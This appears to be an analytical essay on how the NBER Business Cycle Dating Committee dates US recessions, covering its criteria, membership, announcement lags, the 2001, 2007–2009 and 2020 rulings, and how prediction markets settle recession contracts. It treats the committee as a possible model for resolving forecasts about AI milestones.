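# The NBER Business Cycle Dating Committee as a model for dating AI milestones in hindsight

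## The committee: its task, members, criteria and record

Some events, such as recessions, can only be dated in hindsight. When a recession begins, the statistics for that month are not yet available, and when they come out they show a dip that may or may not become a recession. In the United States, a small group of academic economists called the Business Cycle Dating Committee sets the dates. The committee is part of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Months or years later, it announces the month in which a recession began or ended, and journalists, researchers and federal agencies then use that month.

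Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) may need a similar service. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Neither is likely to arrive as a single event on one day, so somebody has to rule afterward on whether a forecast that names a year was right. Forecasters call this resolving the question. The committee has made rulings of this sort about recessions since 1978, and whether it is a usable model for AI depends a good deal on how it works.

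### Peaks, troughs and how to count the months

The committee maintains a chronology of peaks and troughs in US economic activity. A peak is the last month of an expansion, after which activity falls significantly. A trough is the last month of a recession, after which activity rises for a sustained period. A recession runs from a peak to the next trough, and an expansion runs from a trough to the next peak, with no third state. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a set of questions and answers last revised in October 2025, explains that NBER has no separate category for depressions or "double-dip" recessions.

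The committee counts the peak month as part of the expansion, so a recession begins the month after the peak. The 1990–91 recession had its peak in July 1990 and its trough in March 1991, so it lasted eight months, from August 1990 through March 1991. The expansion that followed began in April 1991 and lasted 120 months, through the next peak in March 2001. The committee dates peaks and troughs only to the month.

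The full list goes back to a trough in December 1854 and contains 34 recessions. By NBER's figures, the average recession between 1945 and 2020 lasted about 10 months and the average expansion about 64, so the economy is usually expanding.

The committee dates changes in the direction of economic activity, whereas people often use "recession" to mean any period when the economy is in bad shape. One month after a trough, the economy is officially in an expansion, even though activity is still close to its lowest point and unemployment may be very high. After the trough of June 2009, payroll employment did not get back above its earlier peak until May 2014. When the committee announced its most recent trough, in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021), it added that it had not concluded that the economy was back at normal capacity. This matters for the comparison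 with AI because the committee has only ever dated turns, while the two AI milestones are levels that the world might reach.

### What the members look at

NBER's traditional definition of a recession is a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The three criteria are therefore depth, diffusion and duration, and none has a numerical threshold. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* page calls them "somewhat interchangeable". A downturn has to meet each one to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The committee counted the 2020 downturn as a recession even though it lasted only two months, because the decline was so deep and widespread.

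To find the month of a turning point, the members examine monthly measures of activity across the whole economy. They name six:

- real personal income less transfers, meaning people's income after inflation and without government benefits, which do not arise from production;
- nonfarm payroll employment, from a large government survey of employers;
- employment according to a separate government survey of households;
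- real personal consumption expenditures, or what consumers spend after inflation;
- sales in manufacturing and trade, again after inflation;
- industrial production.

The committee has no fixed rule about which of these measures count or how much. In recent decades the members have put the most weight on the first two. They normally regard the payroll survey as the most reliable comprehensive estimate of employment, as they explained in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020). However, the payroll survey counts people as employed if they are paid while staying at home, and the household survey does not. Both surveys ask about the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so a wave of layoffs on the 20th does not appear until the next month's figures.

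The committee usually learns little from consumer spending, even though it makes up roughly 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). In most recessions, spending accounts for only a small part of the fall in GDP, so its monthly changes are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

The unemployment rate is not on the list. Its drawback is that it has no long-run trend, while economic activity grows over time. The rate was 3.5 percent in both May 1948 and February 2020. It can start to rise while activity is still growing, only more slowly than usual, and it often keeps rising after the trough, as it did for 15 months after March 1991. In Harvard Gazette's *Are we headed toward recession?* (2026), Tyler Goodspeed, an economic historian who was acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in Donald Trump's first term, accepts the NBER definition but adds that someone with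 only a graph of unemployment could do a "pretty good job" of picking out past recessions. He is probably right, but picking out recessions is easier than dating them. Someone who dated the end of the 1990–91 recession from the unemployment graph would have missed the committee's date by more than a year.

Christina and David Romer, both committee members, describe its procedure in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019). The committee finds the highest and lowest month of each series and compares the movement with what the same series did in earlier cycles. Little work remains if the series agree, but if they disagree, the members have to decide which to rely on, and they have no formula for doing so. For instance, they placed one trough in June 2009, eight months before payroll employment stopped falling.

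The list of series has changed considerably over the years. Romer and Romer show that NBER researchers once used figures not adjusted for inflation, such as bank debits and the wholesale price index, and that early postwar researchers relied on the unemployment rate. Since 1978 the committee has used only broad measures in real terms. The weight given to GDP has also varied. When the committee announced its first peak, in June 1980, the data did not yet show a cyclical fall in gross national product (a close relative of GDP). The members decided that the decline in the monthly series was broad enough to announce the peak without waiting for the next quarterly figure.

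The committee separately picks a quarter for each turning point. The main evidence is real GDP and real gross domestic income (GDI), neither of which the government publishes monthly. Both are meant to measure total production, GDP by adding up what people spend and GDI by adding up what they earn. They should match but sometimes differ by enough to matter, and the committee gives them equal weight. The members also look at quarterly averages of the monthly series, especially employment. The chosen quarter usually contains the chosen month, but it doesn't have to. NBER's table has two exceptions since the Second World War, the peaks of July 1953 and February 2020, and in both the quarterly peak falls one quarter before the monthly one.

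The committee does not use the popular two-quarter rule, which defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. Most recessions in its chronology would meet that definition, but the committee avoids it partly because GDP is only one of several indicators and partly because two tiny declines would satisfy the rule.

It can be hard to decide how many recessions there were. Activity peaked in January 1980, fell until July, recovered, and peaked again in July 1981. The committee counted two recessions rather than one long one with a pause in the middle, in part because the major indicators had rebounded strongly in late 1980 and early 1981. NBER says the members make such decisions by judgment and aim, among other things, to keep new dates consistent with old ones. With more than thirty earlier recessions on the list, that aim limits what they can reasonably decide. A body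 that dated AI milestones would have no earlier cases to be consistent with.

NBER still defines a recession as a decline in economic activity, but this definition has critics, including on the committee. Romer and Romer would prefer one that emphasizes slack, the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce. Solomon Fabricant, an NBER economist, suggested much the same idea in 1972.

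### Who sits on it

Martin Feldstein, then NBER's president, set up the committee in its current form in 1978. He appointed specialists on business cycles and the directors of some of NBER's macroeconomics programs. Geoffrey Moore and Victor Zarnowitz, who had worked on the earlier dating, took part until the early 2000s to keep the new dates consistent with the old. Robert Hall of Stanford University was the first chair and served for 46 years. Valerie Ramey, a macroeconomist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who had been a member since 2017, succeeded him in 2024.

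The NBER president appoints the members. According to NBER's questions and answers, the president consults the committee's chair and the chair of NBER's board of directors, but according to *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee*, NBER's notice about the newest member, both must approve. To appoint the committee's chair, the president needs the approval of the board's executive committee. The current president, James Poterba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is also a member of the committee and takes part in its decisions.

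Eight people took part in the July 2021 decision: Hall, Ramey, Poterba, the two Romers (University of California, Berkeley), Robert Gordon (Northwestern University), James Stock (Harvard University) and Mark Watson (Princeton University). NBER has since announced that Hall resigned from the committee and Kristin Forbes of MIT joined. If there have been no other changes, the committee still has eight members, with Ramey as chair.

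Members do not serve fixed terms, and some stay for many years. Jeffrey Frankel of Harvard belonged from 1993 to 2019, apart from several years in Bill Clinton's White House. The committee has no regular meeting schedule either, which Financial Pipeline contrasts with the Federal Reserve's publicly known meeting dates. Frankel told Bloomberg News in 2022 that the committee can go for years without meeting during a long expansion, when members just call or email each other about updates to the website.

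Financial Advisor's *There's No U.S. Recession Until an Obscure Panel of Eggheads Says* reports that the committee does not announce its meetings beforehand and discloses them afterwards only if they end in a formal decision. The committee publishes a written statement for each turning point. In the 2020 and 2021 statements, it explains how the members read each series and lists who took part, but gives no vote count or dissenting opinions. An outsider can check the reasoning against the data but cannot find out whether the decision was close.

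This secrecy could easily breed suspicion, particularly as some members have held senior government posts. Christina Romer chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and past members include Greg Mankiw, who chaired it under George W. Bush, and Ben Bernanke, who went on to chair the Federal Reserve. Frankel says that politics "never came up, not once" and that nobody has ever attacked the committee on political grounds. He was a member for most of three decades, so he is well informed but not neutral. The committee's approach to elections is perhaps better evidence. It does not time its announcements to avoid them, because it believes a delay would also help one side.

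### How a private body became the arbiter

NBER, founded in 1920, took on this role without being asked by any government. Its first research director, Wesley Clair Mitchell, wanted to study how prices, output, credit and much else behaved over the business cycle, and for his research he first had to mark where each cycle began and ended.

Romer and Romer searched old NBER volumes and found that the earliest dates came from *Business Annals*, Willard Thorp's summary of what people at the time wrote about the state of business, and from a handful of statistical indexes of business activity. Simon Kuznets supervised the statistical side of setting the dates. NBER published the first set in its *News-Bulletin* of March 1, 1929. By 1936 Mitchell and his colleague Arthur Burns were using forty series to date the Great Depression, including pig iron production, freight car loadings and business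 failures.

Burns and Mitchell set out their method in 1946 in *Measuring Business Cycles*. A rise and fall in a single series had to last at least 15 months to count as a cycle, and if the series went flat around its high point, they took the last month of the flat stretch as the peak. For the economy as a whole they relied more on judgment and gave no fixed weights to the various series, much as the committee does today. They admitted that most of the dates "were originally fixed in something of a hurry". The book still became the standard work, and Michael Bordo, an economic historian at Rutgers University, called it "the bible on the subject" in an interview with Bloomberg News.

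The decisive step came in October 1961, when the US Department of Commerce launched a monthly publication called *Business Cycle Developments* and included NBER's peaks and troughs. NBER stresses that the department printed the dates without endorsing them, while Romer and Romer think the department treated them as essentially official. Both descriptions seem fair, since the US government kept printing NBER's dates in later publications and has never compiled a chronology of its own, so it has in effect chosen NBER's. The statistical agencies also defer to NBER. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Business cycle timeline* that the chronology is the work of a private, nonpartisan institution, and the Census Bureau credits NBER in its historical table of *Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*.

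The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2020), thinks it is probably wise to leave the dating of recessions to people outside government, because the dates have political consequences. Bordo likewise attributes the respect for NBER's dates partly to its independence from government. In Japan, however, a government office sets the dates, according to *Toto y el EMAE*, a column in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito.

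NBER published dates for 32 years before the Commerce Department reprinted them, and for 49 years before there was a committee. Researchers used the dates because they were useful, and they became authoritative only later. A new dating committee for AI would have to ask people to accept its rulings before it had any such record.

### Twelve announcements

Before 1978 NBER did not formally announce new dates. They appeared in its books and articles, often with little explanation. Since then the committee has announced twelve turning points (six peaks and six troughs). The last column of the table gives the announcement lag, which is NBER's count of the months between the turning point and the announcement.

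| Turning point | Type | Announcement | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | Peak | June 3, 1980 | 5 |
| July 1980 | Trough | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | Peak | January 6, 1982 | 6 |
| November 1982 | Trough | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | Peak | April 25, 1991 | 9 |
| March 1991 | Trough | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | Peak | November 26, 2001 | 8 |
| November 2001 | Trough | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
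| December 2007 | Peak | December 1, 2008 | 12 |
| June 2009 | Trough | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | Peak | June 8, 2020 | 4 |
| April 2020 | Trough | July 19, 2021 | 15 |

On average, the committee announces a peak about 7 months after it occurs and a trough about 15 months after. The shortest lag was 4 months and the longest was 21. The committee has no deadline, so its members wait until they are sure that the turn was real and until the statistical agencies have made their usual corrections to the data. Announcements of troughs have become slower, from an average of 10 months for the two troughs in the 1980s to almost 18 for the four since then.

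Lags like these make the announcements useless as a warning. Three of the six recessions (1990–91, 2001 and 2020) were already over or in their last month when the committee announced that they had begun. On July 8, 1981, the committee declared that the economy had been expanding since the previous summer, but it later dated the end of that expansion to the same month. Because it waits so long, the committee has not so far had to change any date it has announced.

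The committee has also issued memos that don't name a date. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*, an index of everything the committee has issued since 1979, lists seven of them alongside the twelve announcements. Three are from 1979, before the committee had dated anything. Another came out in January 2008, one month after the peak and eleven months before the committee announced it.

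The index ends with the announcement of July 19, 2021, and NBER's chronology ends with the trough of April 2020. Nothing suggests that a new announcement is close. In Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), published on November 25, 2026, the economist Menzie Chinn reviewed the series the committee follows and mentioned no new turning point. He found GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter, with the labor market lagging behind output and consumer spending flat over the latest two months of data. If there has been no peak, November 2026 was the 79th month of the current expansion. But the committee has taken up to 12 months to announce a peak, so one from the preceding year could still be unannounced.

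## The 2007–2009 recession: why the committee waits and how forecasts are settled meanwhile

The committee issued three statements on the recession of 2007–2009, the longest since the Second World War. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) dated the peak to December 2007. In NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010* (2010), the committee declined to name a trough. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) dated the trough to June 2009. The series the committee follows turned in different months at both ends of the recession. The table gives their turning points in the data the committee had when it decided.

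| Series | High point | Low point |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | December 2007 | December 2009 |
| Household-survey employment | November 2007 | December 2009 |
| Real personal income less transfers | December 2007 | October 2009 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 | June 2009 |
| Industrial production | January 2008 | June 2009 |
| Real GDP (quarterly) | Second quarter of 2008 | Second quarter of 2009 |
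| Real GDI (quarterly) | Third quarter of 2007 | Second and third quarters of 2009, almost equal |
| **Committee's date** | **December 2007** | **June 2009** |

### Dating the peak

The committee published a memo, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), in the first month of what it later called a recession. It named no new date but explained what it needs before naming one. The committee waits until activity has fallen far enough to meet the depth criterion, so that the fall would still count as a recession if activity started rising again at once. It also called real GDP "the single best measure of aggregate economic activity".

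GDP turned out to fit worst. According to IndustryWeek's *Officially, U.S. in Recession Since December 2007*, it shrank at a 0.2 percent pace in the last quarter of 2007, grew at 0.8 and 2.8 percent in the next two quarters, and shrank at 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2008. If those figures were right, the economy produced more in the spring of 2008 than at any time in 2007. GDI, which in principle should equal GDP, had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. The members conceded that the two estimates together gave no clear peak date.

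The employment data were much clearer. The payroll count had fallen every month since December 2007. The household survey showed employment peaking a month earlier and recovering briefly in April 2008. Real personal income less transfers fluctuated just below its December level until June, then fell. By October, industrial production was 4.7 percent below its January peak, even though oil producers had just resumed work after hurricanes. Only manufacturing and trade sales held up until June, and the members considered them an imperfect measure of output because they exclude services and include imported goods.

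Seven members made the decision by conference call on Friday, November 28, three days after Christina Romer resigned from the committee. They first determined that the decline was large enough to be a recession, then identified the month it began. Several series, including consumer spending, had dropped sharply in recent months, so by November there was little doubt that this was a recession, but the month was harder to determine.

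Jeffrey Frankel, speaking only for himself, explained the choice on the day of the announcement. In *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* (Frankel, 2008), he pointed out that the average of the two output peaks falls at midnight on New Year's Eve 2007, but he called this method "simple-minded". He thought that output had been on a rough plateau from the fall of 2007 to the summer of 2008, and that the committee gave employment the most weight because its peak was clearer. His favorite indicator, total hours worked, had also peaked in December.

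This is a sensible way to choose, but the committee had other options. In January 2008 the members had singled out GDP. That December, when GDP diverged from nearly everything else, they listed GDI beside it as equally reliable and relied mainly on employment to choose the month. A critic could say they picked their indicator after seeing the data. The best defense is that most of the other series also peaked within a month or so of December 2007.

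The members also had to pick a quarter for the peak. When a monthly peak falls in the last month of a quarter, NBER's procedure lets them choose either that quarter or the next. They chose the fourth quarter of 2007 because payroll employment and GDI were both lower in the following quarter and GDP was only slightly higher.

Ten days later the committee corrected its statement but kept the same date. It had used a GDP price index to adjust the sales figures for inflation, and it replaced the result with the government's own inflation-adjusted series.

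### Declining to date the trough

By April 2010 many people expected the committee to announce that the recession had ended the previous summer. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Premature’ to say recession has ended, economists’ committee says* (2010) reported that GDP had been growing since the third quarter of 2009, after four straight quarters of decline. Employers had added 162,000 jobs in March, the most in three years.

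The committee met in Cambridge on April 8 and announced four days later that naming a date would be "premature". The members agreed that most indicators had turned up, but many of the figures were still preliminary. They added that they act only on actual indicators, not forecasts, so a member's confidence that the recovery would continue could not count as evidence. They also reviewed the December 2007 peak and reaffirmed it.

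At least one member disagreed in public. Robert Gordon said that the recession had ended in the second quarter of 2009, according to econtufte's *Dissent on Recessions end* (2010), an economics class blog post about a New York Times article. He cited how far GDP had recovered and a private firm's estimates, which had a good record of anticipating the official ones. The blog is a second-hand source, but Brookings' *Who Decides When The Recession Ends?* (2010), an op-ed published a week after the committee's statement, also says that Gordon and Frankel believed the recession was probably over. It describes the members who were not yet confident as a "sizeable majority". The committee publishes no votes, so outsiders rarely see such a split.

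The labor economist who wrote the op-ed agreed with Gordon and Frankel on the facts but thought the majority's caution was understandable. Payrolls had grown noticeably in only one of the previous four months. Private payrolls had grown only 0.06 percent since November, and more than 450,000 people a week were filing new unemployment insurance claims. Revisions could have made the labor market look even weaker.

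Gordon had named the same quarter that the committee chose five months later, so the extra wait did not change the answer. I don't think this shows that the majority was wrong to wait, because they could not have known in April that the recovery would last through the summer.

### Dating the trough

The committee waited until the government had revised the national accounts on July 30 and August 27, 2010. The revisions clarified how GDP and GDI had moved in 2009. The average of the two was lowest in the second quarter, and both grew strongly in the fourth, so the committee ruled out a trough later than the third quarter.

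To choose the month of the trough, the committee had new monthly estimates of GDP and GDI from James Stock and Mark Watson, who had joined it since 2008, and another monthly GDP estimate from the forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers. Both GDP estimates were lowest in June 2009, and the GDI estimate was lowest in July. Sales and industrial production were also lowest in June. However, total hours worked and real personal income less transfers kept falling until October, and both measures of employment fell until December.

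The members gave three reasons for overriding the later dates. Employment often keeps falling after output recovers, as it did for 21 months after the trough of November 2001. Personal income, unlike GDI, leaves out some of what the economy earns, such as the profits companies keep. And a trough in October or December would have been in a quarter when output was growing strongly.

The committee therefore relied mainly on employment to date the peak and on output to date the trough. Past cycles gave the members good reason to do this, but anyone who had learned from the 2008 announcement to watch payrolls would have dated the end of the recession six months too late, or eight months too late based on later, revised figures.

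### What the committee waits for

One reason for the delay is data revision. In April 2010 the members would have had to choose a month using figures that the government was about to replace. Frankel had also hoped that revisions would help date the peak. In December 2008 he wrote that, with luck, those due the following July would narrow the gap between GDP and GDI.

Before dating a trough, the committee also needs a recovery strong enough that a new fall would count as a new recession. Frankel gave this reason in the Belfer Center's *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim End of Recession* (2010), posted on the day of the September announcement. If activity had turned down again in the fall of 2009 and dropped below its June level, the members would probably have treated the summer as a pause in one long recession, and June would not have been the trough. By the second quarter of 2010, the average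 of GDP and GDI was 3.1 percent above its low, though still 1.3 percent below its earlier peak. The members judged this recovery strong enough and stated that any future downturn would be a new recession.

The two recessions of the early 1980s, which NBER separates by a 12-month expansion, show why this matters. If the committee had treated them as one, the recession would have lasted 34 months, almost twice as long as that of 2007–2009. The committee announced the first trough just as activity was peaking again, but the date stood because the economy had already recovered strongly for a year. If the committee had instead announced the trough in the fall of 1980 and the recovery had failed that winter, it might have had to withdraw the date.

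Better statistics would shorten only part of the wait. Even with perfect, immediate data, nobody could have known in July 2009 that June was the trough, because that depended on what the economy did next. A committee dating AI milestones would have the same problem with any that require a change to last.

### The complaint about lateness

Frankel summed up the usual press reaction in an imaginary headline about "Ivy Tower Eggheads" who have finally worked out what everybody else already knew. He replied that the committee's job is to be "definitive, authoritative, but not fast", because changing its dates later would confuse everyone who uses them, from econometric researchers to political speechwriters. He wrote that the committee deliberately gets there last and lets pundits, forecasters and financial newsletters compete to be first.

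He also answered people who wanted the committee to use the two-quarter rule. On December 1, 2008, the published figures did not yet show two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, so following that rule would have meant waiting even longer.

In 2010 some critics complained instead that the committee had declared the recession over too early. InvestmentNews' *Remember that recession?* (2010) remarked that the end of the recession would surprise the 14.9 million unemployed, 6.2 million of whom had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Frankel replied that the economy still felt bad because it was bad, though it was no longer getting worse. He noted that some people accused the committee of being both too late and too early.

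His defense works well for researchers, who lose little by waiting a year, but not for a business or government that needed to know in the spring of 2008, and Frankel did not claim it did. The delay does not seem to have hurt the committee's standing. Two weeks after the 2008 announcement, the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) still called it the generally recognized arbiter. But people who bet on recessions need an answer by a set date, and they have tried several ways of getting one.

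### Contracts that settle on GDP

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens, so the price can be read as a rough probability. Intrade, an online exchange, offered such a contract on a US recession in 2008. According to the rules reproduced in *InTrade’s Strangely Misnamed Recession Bet* (2008), it paid out if real GDP fell in any two consecutive quarters from the fourth quarter of 2007 to the fourth quarter of 2008. Intrade used the "final" estimate for each quarter, which the government publishes about three months after the quarter ends, and ignored any change made after the contract expired.

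The exchange had already tightened these rules once. For the 2007 contract, it accepted the economist James Hamilton's suggestion to use whatever the government's table showed on February 15, 2008, according to Institutional Economics' *More on TEN’s US 2007 Recession Contract*. The choice of estimate can change the result. A reader of the Intrade post listed successive figures for 2001, and under the two-quarter test, the answer is No with the original final estimates, Yes with those of July 2002, and No again with those of August 2008.

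The contract's price was easy to misread. *The US Recession that Isn't* (skirchner, 2008) reported a price of 44.9 percent on April 30, 2008, and warned that the committee might declare a recession even if the contract paid nothing. A week later, when the recession was in its fifth month, *No Recession in 2008?* (Macro Market Musings, 2008) put the price at only 30 percent. Television pundits cited the falling price as evidence that there would be no contraction.

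GDP fell in the third and fourth quarters of 2008, which satisfied the rule, but the final fourth-quarter figure was not due until March 2009. The reader who listed the 2001 figures had also proposed a contract on whether the committee would find that any month of 2008 was in a recession, and thought it might take until 2010 to settle. It would have settled on December 1, 2008, sooner than a contract based on the GDP rule, although the committee is usually slower.

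The recession contract on Kalshi, a US exchange, settles only on GDP, although its terms, *NBERRECSS*, have NBER in their name. The contract pays if the most recent estimates show two consecutive quarters of falling GDP in the specified period, and later revisions don't count. For the 2025 contract, the period was 2024 and 2025, according to Kalshi's *Recession this year?*, and the last possible settlement came with the government's first estimate for the final quarter, called the advance estimate, which is normally published about a month after the quarter ends.

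### Contracts that involve the committee

Polymarket, a rival exchange, used GDP alone in 2024. Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession?* (2024) pointed out that the fourth-quarter figure would not come out until January, after the contract's year-end deadline. According to the copy of the rules in Struct's *US recession in 2025* and on Orrery, Polymarket's 2025 contract paid if GDP fell in two consecutive quarters from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, or if NBER announced by December 31, 2025, that a recession had occurred in 2025. If the latest estimate of third-quarter GDP growth was negative at year-end, the market would stay open until the advance estimate for the fourth quarter came out.

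The 2026 version, which Orrery's *US recession by end of 2026?* reproduces, is more generous. NBER may announce a recession at any point in 2025 or 2026, and it has until the advance estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026. The clause about keeping the market open still refers to the third quarter of 2025, apparently left over from the year before. If the wording leads to a dispute, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA decide the outcome.

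Econbrowser's *“Recession” Odds* (2025) reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were very similar in April 2025 despite the different rules, and questioned whether bettors understood the distinction. They may have, since the NBER clause only makes a difference if the committee announces a recession before the deadline and GDP has not fallen for two quarters. The committee's average lag of seven months leaves little time for that to happen.

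Another Kalshi market, on when the next recession will start, does rely on the committee. It settles on the quarter that NBER gives for the peak, even if the peak month falls in a different quarter, according to Solflare's *When will the next US recession start?*. Under that rule, the February 2020 peak would count as the fourth quarter of 2019. CoinRithm's *When will the next US recession start?* shows an end date of December 31, 2026, and almost no trading.

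Questions on Manifold, where people bet play money, have used both long and short deadlines. *Did the US enter a recession before the end of 2024?* gave the committee until the end of 2025 to declare that a recession had begun in 2023 or 2024. A full year would have been just enough time for it to announce the December 2007 peak. *Will the NBER Announce the US is in recession during 2025 by* (2025) required the announcement within the same year, which its creator admitted effectively excluded a recession starting in mid-December. The creator preferred NBER to a GDP rule partly because a government could not fake the result as easily, but this advantage is limited because the committee relies on government statistics too.

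Metaculus, a forecasting site without cash bets, can wait longer, which gives the committee time to announce its dates. Metaculus' *Will the US enter a recession before the following dates?* (2022) stopped taking forecasts at the end of 2024 but is scheduled to resolve on January 2, 2027. Metaculus' *Will a recession begin in the United States in the following years?* (2024) closes to forecasts at the end of 2029 and is due to resolve in January 2032. Tamay's earlier question, *If the US enters a recession, how many months will the economic contraction last?* (2019), closed to forecasts in September 2020. It resolved at two months on July 19, 2021, the day the committee announced the April 2020 trough. The community had forecast 6.77 months.

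### Asking about GDP instead

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters avoids the issue. It asks for the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four, rather than the probability of a recession, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The figure for the quarter after the survey is called the anxious index, and it was 24.0 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*.

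Each of these forecasts can be checked as soon as the GDP figure comes out. One quarter of falling GDP is not a recession, but researchers can later compare the forecasts with the committee's dates. *Are We in a Recession?*, a Philadelphia Fed study with data up to early 2014, found that the current-quarter forecasts averaged about 60 percent during recessions and 12 percent at other times. The survey therefore gives useful information about recessions without anyone having to define one. A similar survey about AI could ask about measurable things such as employment in particular occupations, but there would be no past rulings to compare the answers with.

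### A recession that begins in October

To see how much the rules matter, suppose a recession began in October 2025. GDP rises in the third quarter, then falls in the fourth quarter and in the first quarter of 2026. In July 2026 the committee announces that the peak was in September 2025, because a recession begins the month after the peak. The table shows whether a recession began in 2025 under each rule, with the older rules moved to that year.

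| Rule | Result | When it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Intrade's 2008 rule | No | By the final estimate for the fourth quarter |
| Polymarket's 2025 rule | No | December 31, 2025 |
| Kalshi's 2025 GDP rule | No | Advance estimate for the fourth quarter |
| Manifold, same-year announcement | No | End of 2025 |
| Manifold, one extra year | Yes | July 2026 |
| Kalshi's NBER market | Third or fourth quarter of 2025, whichever NBER names | July 2026 |
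| A Metaculus question that waits for the committee | Yes | July 2026 or later |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No ruling on a recession; GDP fell in two quarters | As each GDP figure comes out |

Four of the rules give the wrong answer for 2025. The GDP contracts fail because only one of the two negative quarters falls within their period. The following year's contracts would count both. Robinhood's *Recession this year?*, which gives Kalshi's rule for 2026, counts negative quarters in 2025 or 2026, so the contract would pay in the spring of 2026 for a recession that began in 2025. Robinhood's *Recession in 2027* explicitly allows the last quarter of 2026 and the first of 2027 to form a qualifying pair.

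Suppose the recession was milder, and GDP fell in the fourth quarter but rose slightly in the first while employment kept falling. The contracts that use only GDP would never pay out on it. Polymarket's 2026 contract would pay out in July, when the committee announced the recession.

The worst of these outcomes is the No from a contract that depends on the committee but closes before it has ruled. On December 31, 2025, the committee had not yet decided whether there was a recession. That is different from finding that there was none, but a contract with only two possible results cannot record the difference. A question about an AI milestone that depends on a slow committee should either allow it several years to rule or include a third result, "not yet decided".

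## The recessions of 2001 and 2020 and the two weak quarters of 2022: a definition without fixed weights

Many recession contracts are settled by the rule that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession, because anyone can apply it as soon as the GDP figures come out. The committee instead uses judgment, with no thresholds for its criteria or fixed weights for its indicators. In 2001 it declared a recession before GDP had fallen for two quarters in a row. In 2020 it declared one that lasted two months, and in 2022 it declared none, although GDP had apparently fallen for two quarters.

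### March 2001: employment outweighs GDP

On November 26, 2001, the committee announced that the economy had peaked in March. The GDP figures published by then showed a slight rise in the second quarter and a fall only in the third. In *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001*, Hall, Feldstein and colleagues (2001) explained that the committee gave GDP "relatively little weight" because it is measured only quarterly and its revisions are large and frequent.

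The committee relied mainly on employment, the broadest monthly series. Employment had peaked in March 2001 and fallen about 0.7 percent by October, roughly two-thirds of the average loss in the previous six recessions. Industrial production had fallen by close to 6 percent, more than in an average recession, but it had been falling since the previous autumn, while the rest of the economy grew fast enough to keep total employment rising until March. Real personal income less transfers had not yet peaked.

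The committee's members were not sure that the decline was large enough until they saw the October employment figures, the first to reflect the attacks of September 11. The committee accepted that without the attacks the downturn might have been too mild to count as a recession.

The members also published a table showing when each series peaked in earlier recessions, in months before (minus) or after (plus) the committee's date.

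| Series | 1960 | 1969 | 1973 | 1980 | 1981 | 1990 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0 | +3 | +11 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Income | +1 | +8 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | None yet |
| Industrial production | −3 | −2 | 0 | −7 | 0 | +2 | −6 |
| Sales | −3 | −2 | 0 | −10 | −6 | +1 | −7 |

Income had peaked within a month of the official date in five of the six earlier recessions, and employment in only three. Someone who had studied this record beforehand would have watched income, which was still rising in November 2001. The committee explained that income measures what households can buy, and that cheaper imports and fast productivity growth had raised their purchasing power while jobs were disappearing. Because income often doesn't fall much in recessions, the members considered employment "probably the single most reliable indicator". These arguments are reasonable, but the definition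 did not require the committee to give employment more weight than income.

The two-quarter test gives different answers for 2001 depending on which GDP figures are used, as the Intrade example showed. In July 2002 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the figures, published revisions in which GDP fell in each of the first three quarters of 2001. In a memo on the committee's procedure, Hall, Feldstein and colleagues (2003) pointed out that anyone following the two-quarter rule could not have declared the recession until August 2002. By July 2008, further revisions had left declines only in the first and third quarters.

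### November 2001: output outweighs employment

The end of the recession was harder to date because output grew while employment kept falling. In April 2003 the committee said it needed more time to interpret this combination (NBER, 2003). On July 17 it announced that the recession had ended in November 2001. Since that month, payrolls had shrunk by almost a million jobs and the unemployment rate had risen from 5.6 to 6.4 percent.

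NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003) reports that GDP was 4.0 percent above its low and 3.3 percent above its pre-recession peak, so the committee would have treated any later downturn as a new recession. Income and sales had also passed their old peaks, while employment and industrial production remained well below theirs. The committee called GDP the "single best measure" of economic activity, 20 months after giving it little weight. Its list of where a recession is visible now began with real GDP, which was not on the 2001 list of industrial production, employment, income and sales.

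The committee first ruled out a trough in December 2001 or later because GDP grew strongly in the fourth quarter. Sales and a private firm's monthly GDP estimates were lowest in September, but income, employment and industrial production were all lower in October and November. The members also attributed part of September's weakness to the attacks, and NBER's practice is to discount temporary movements with unusual causes, such as strikes. That left October and November, and most of the evidence favored November.

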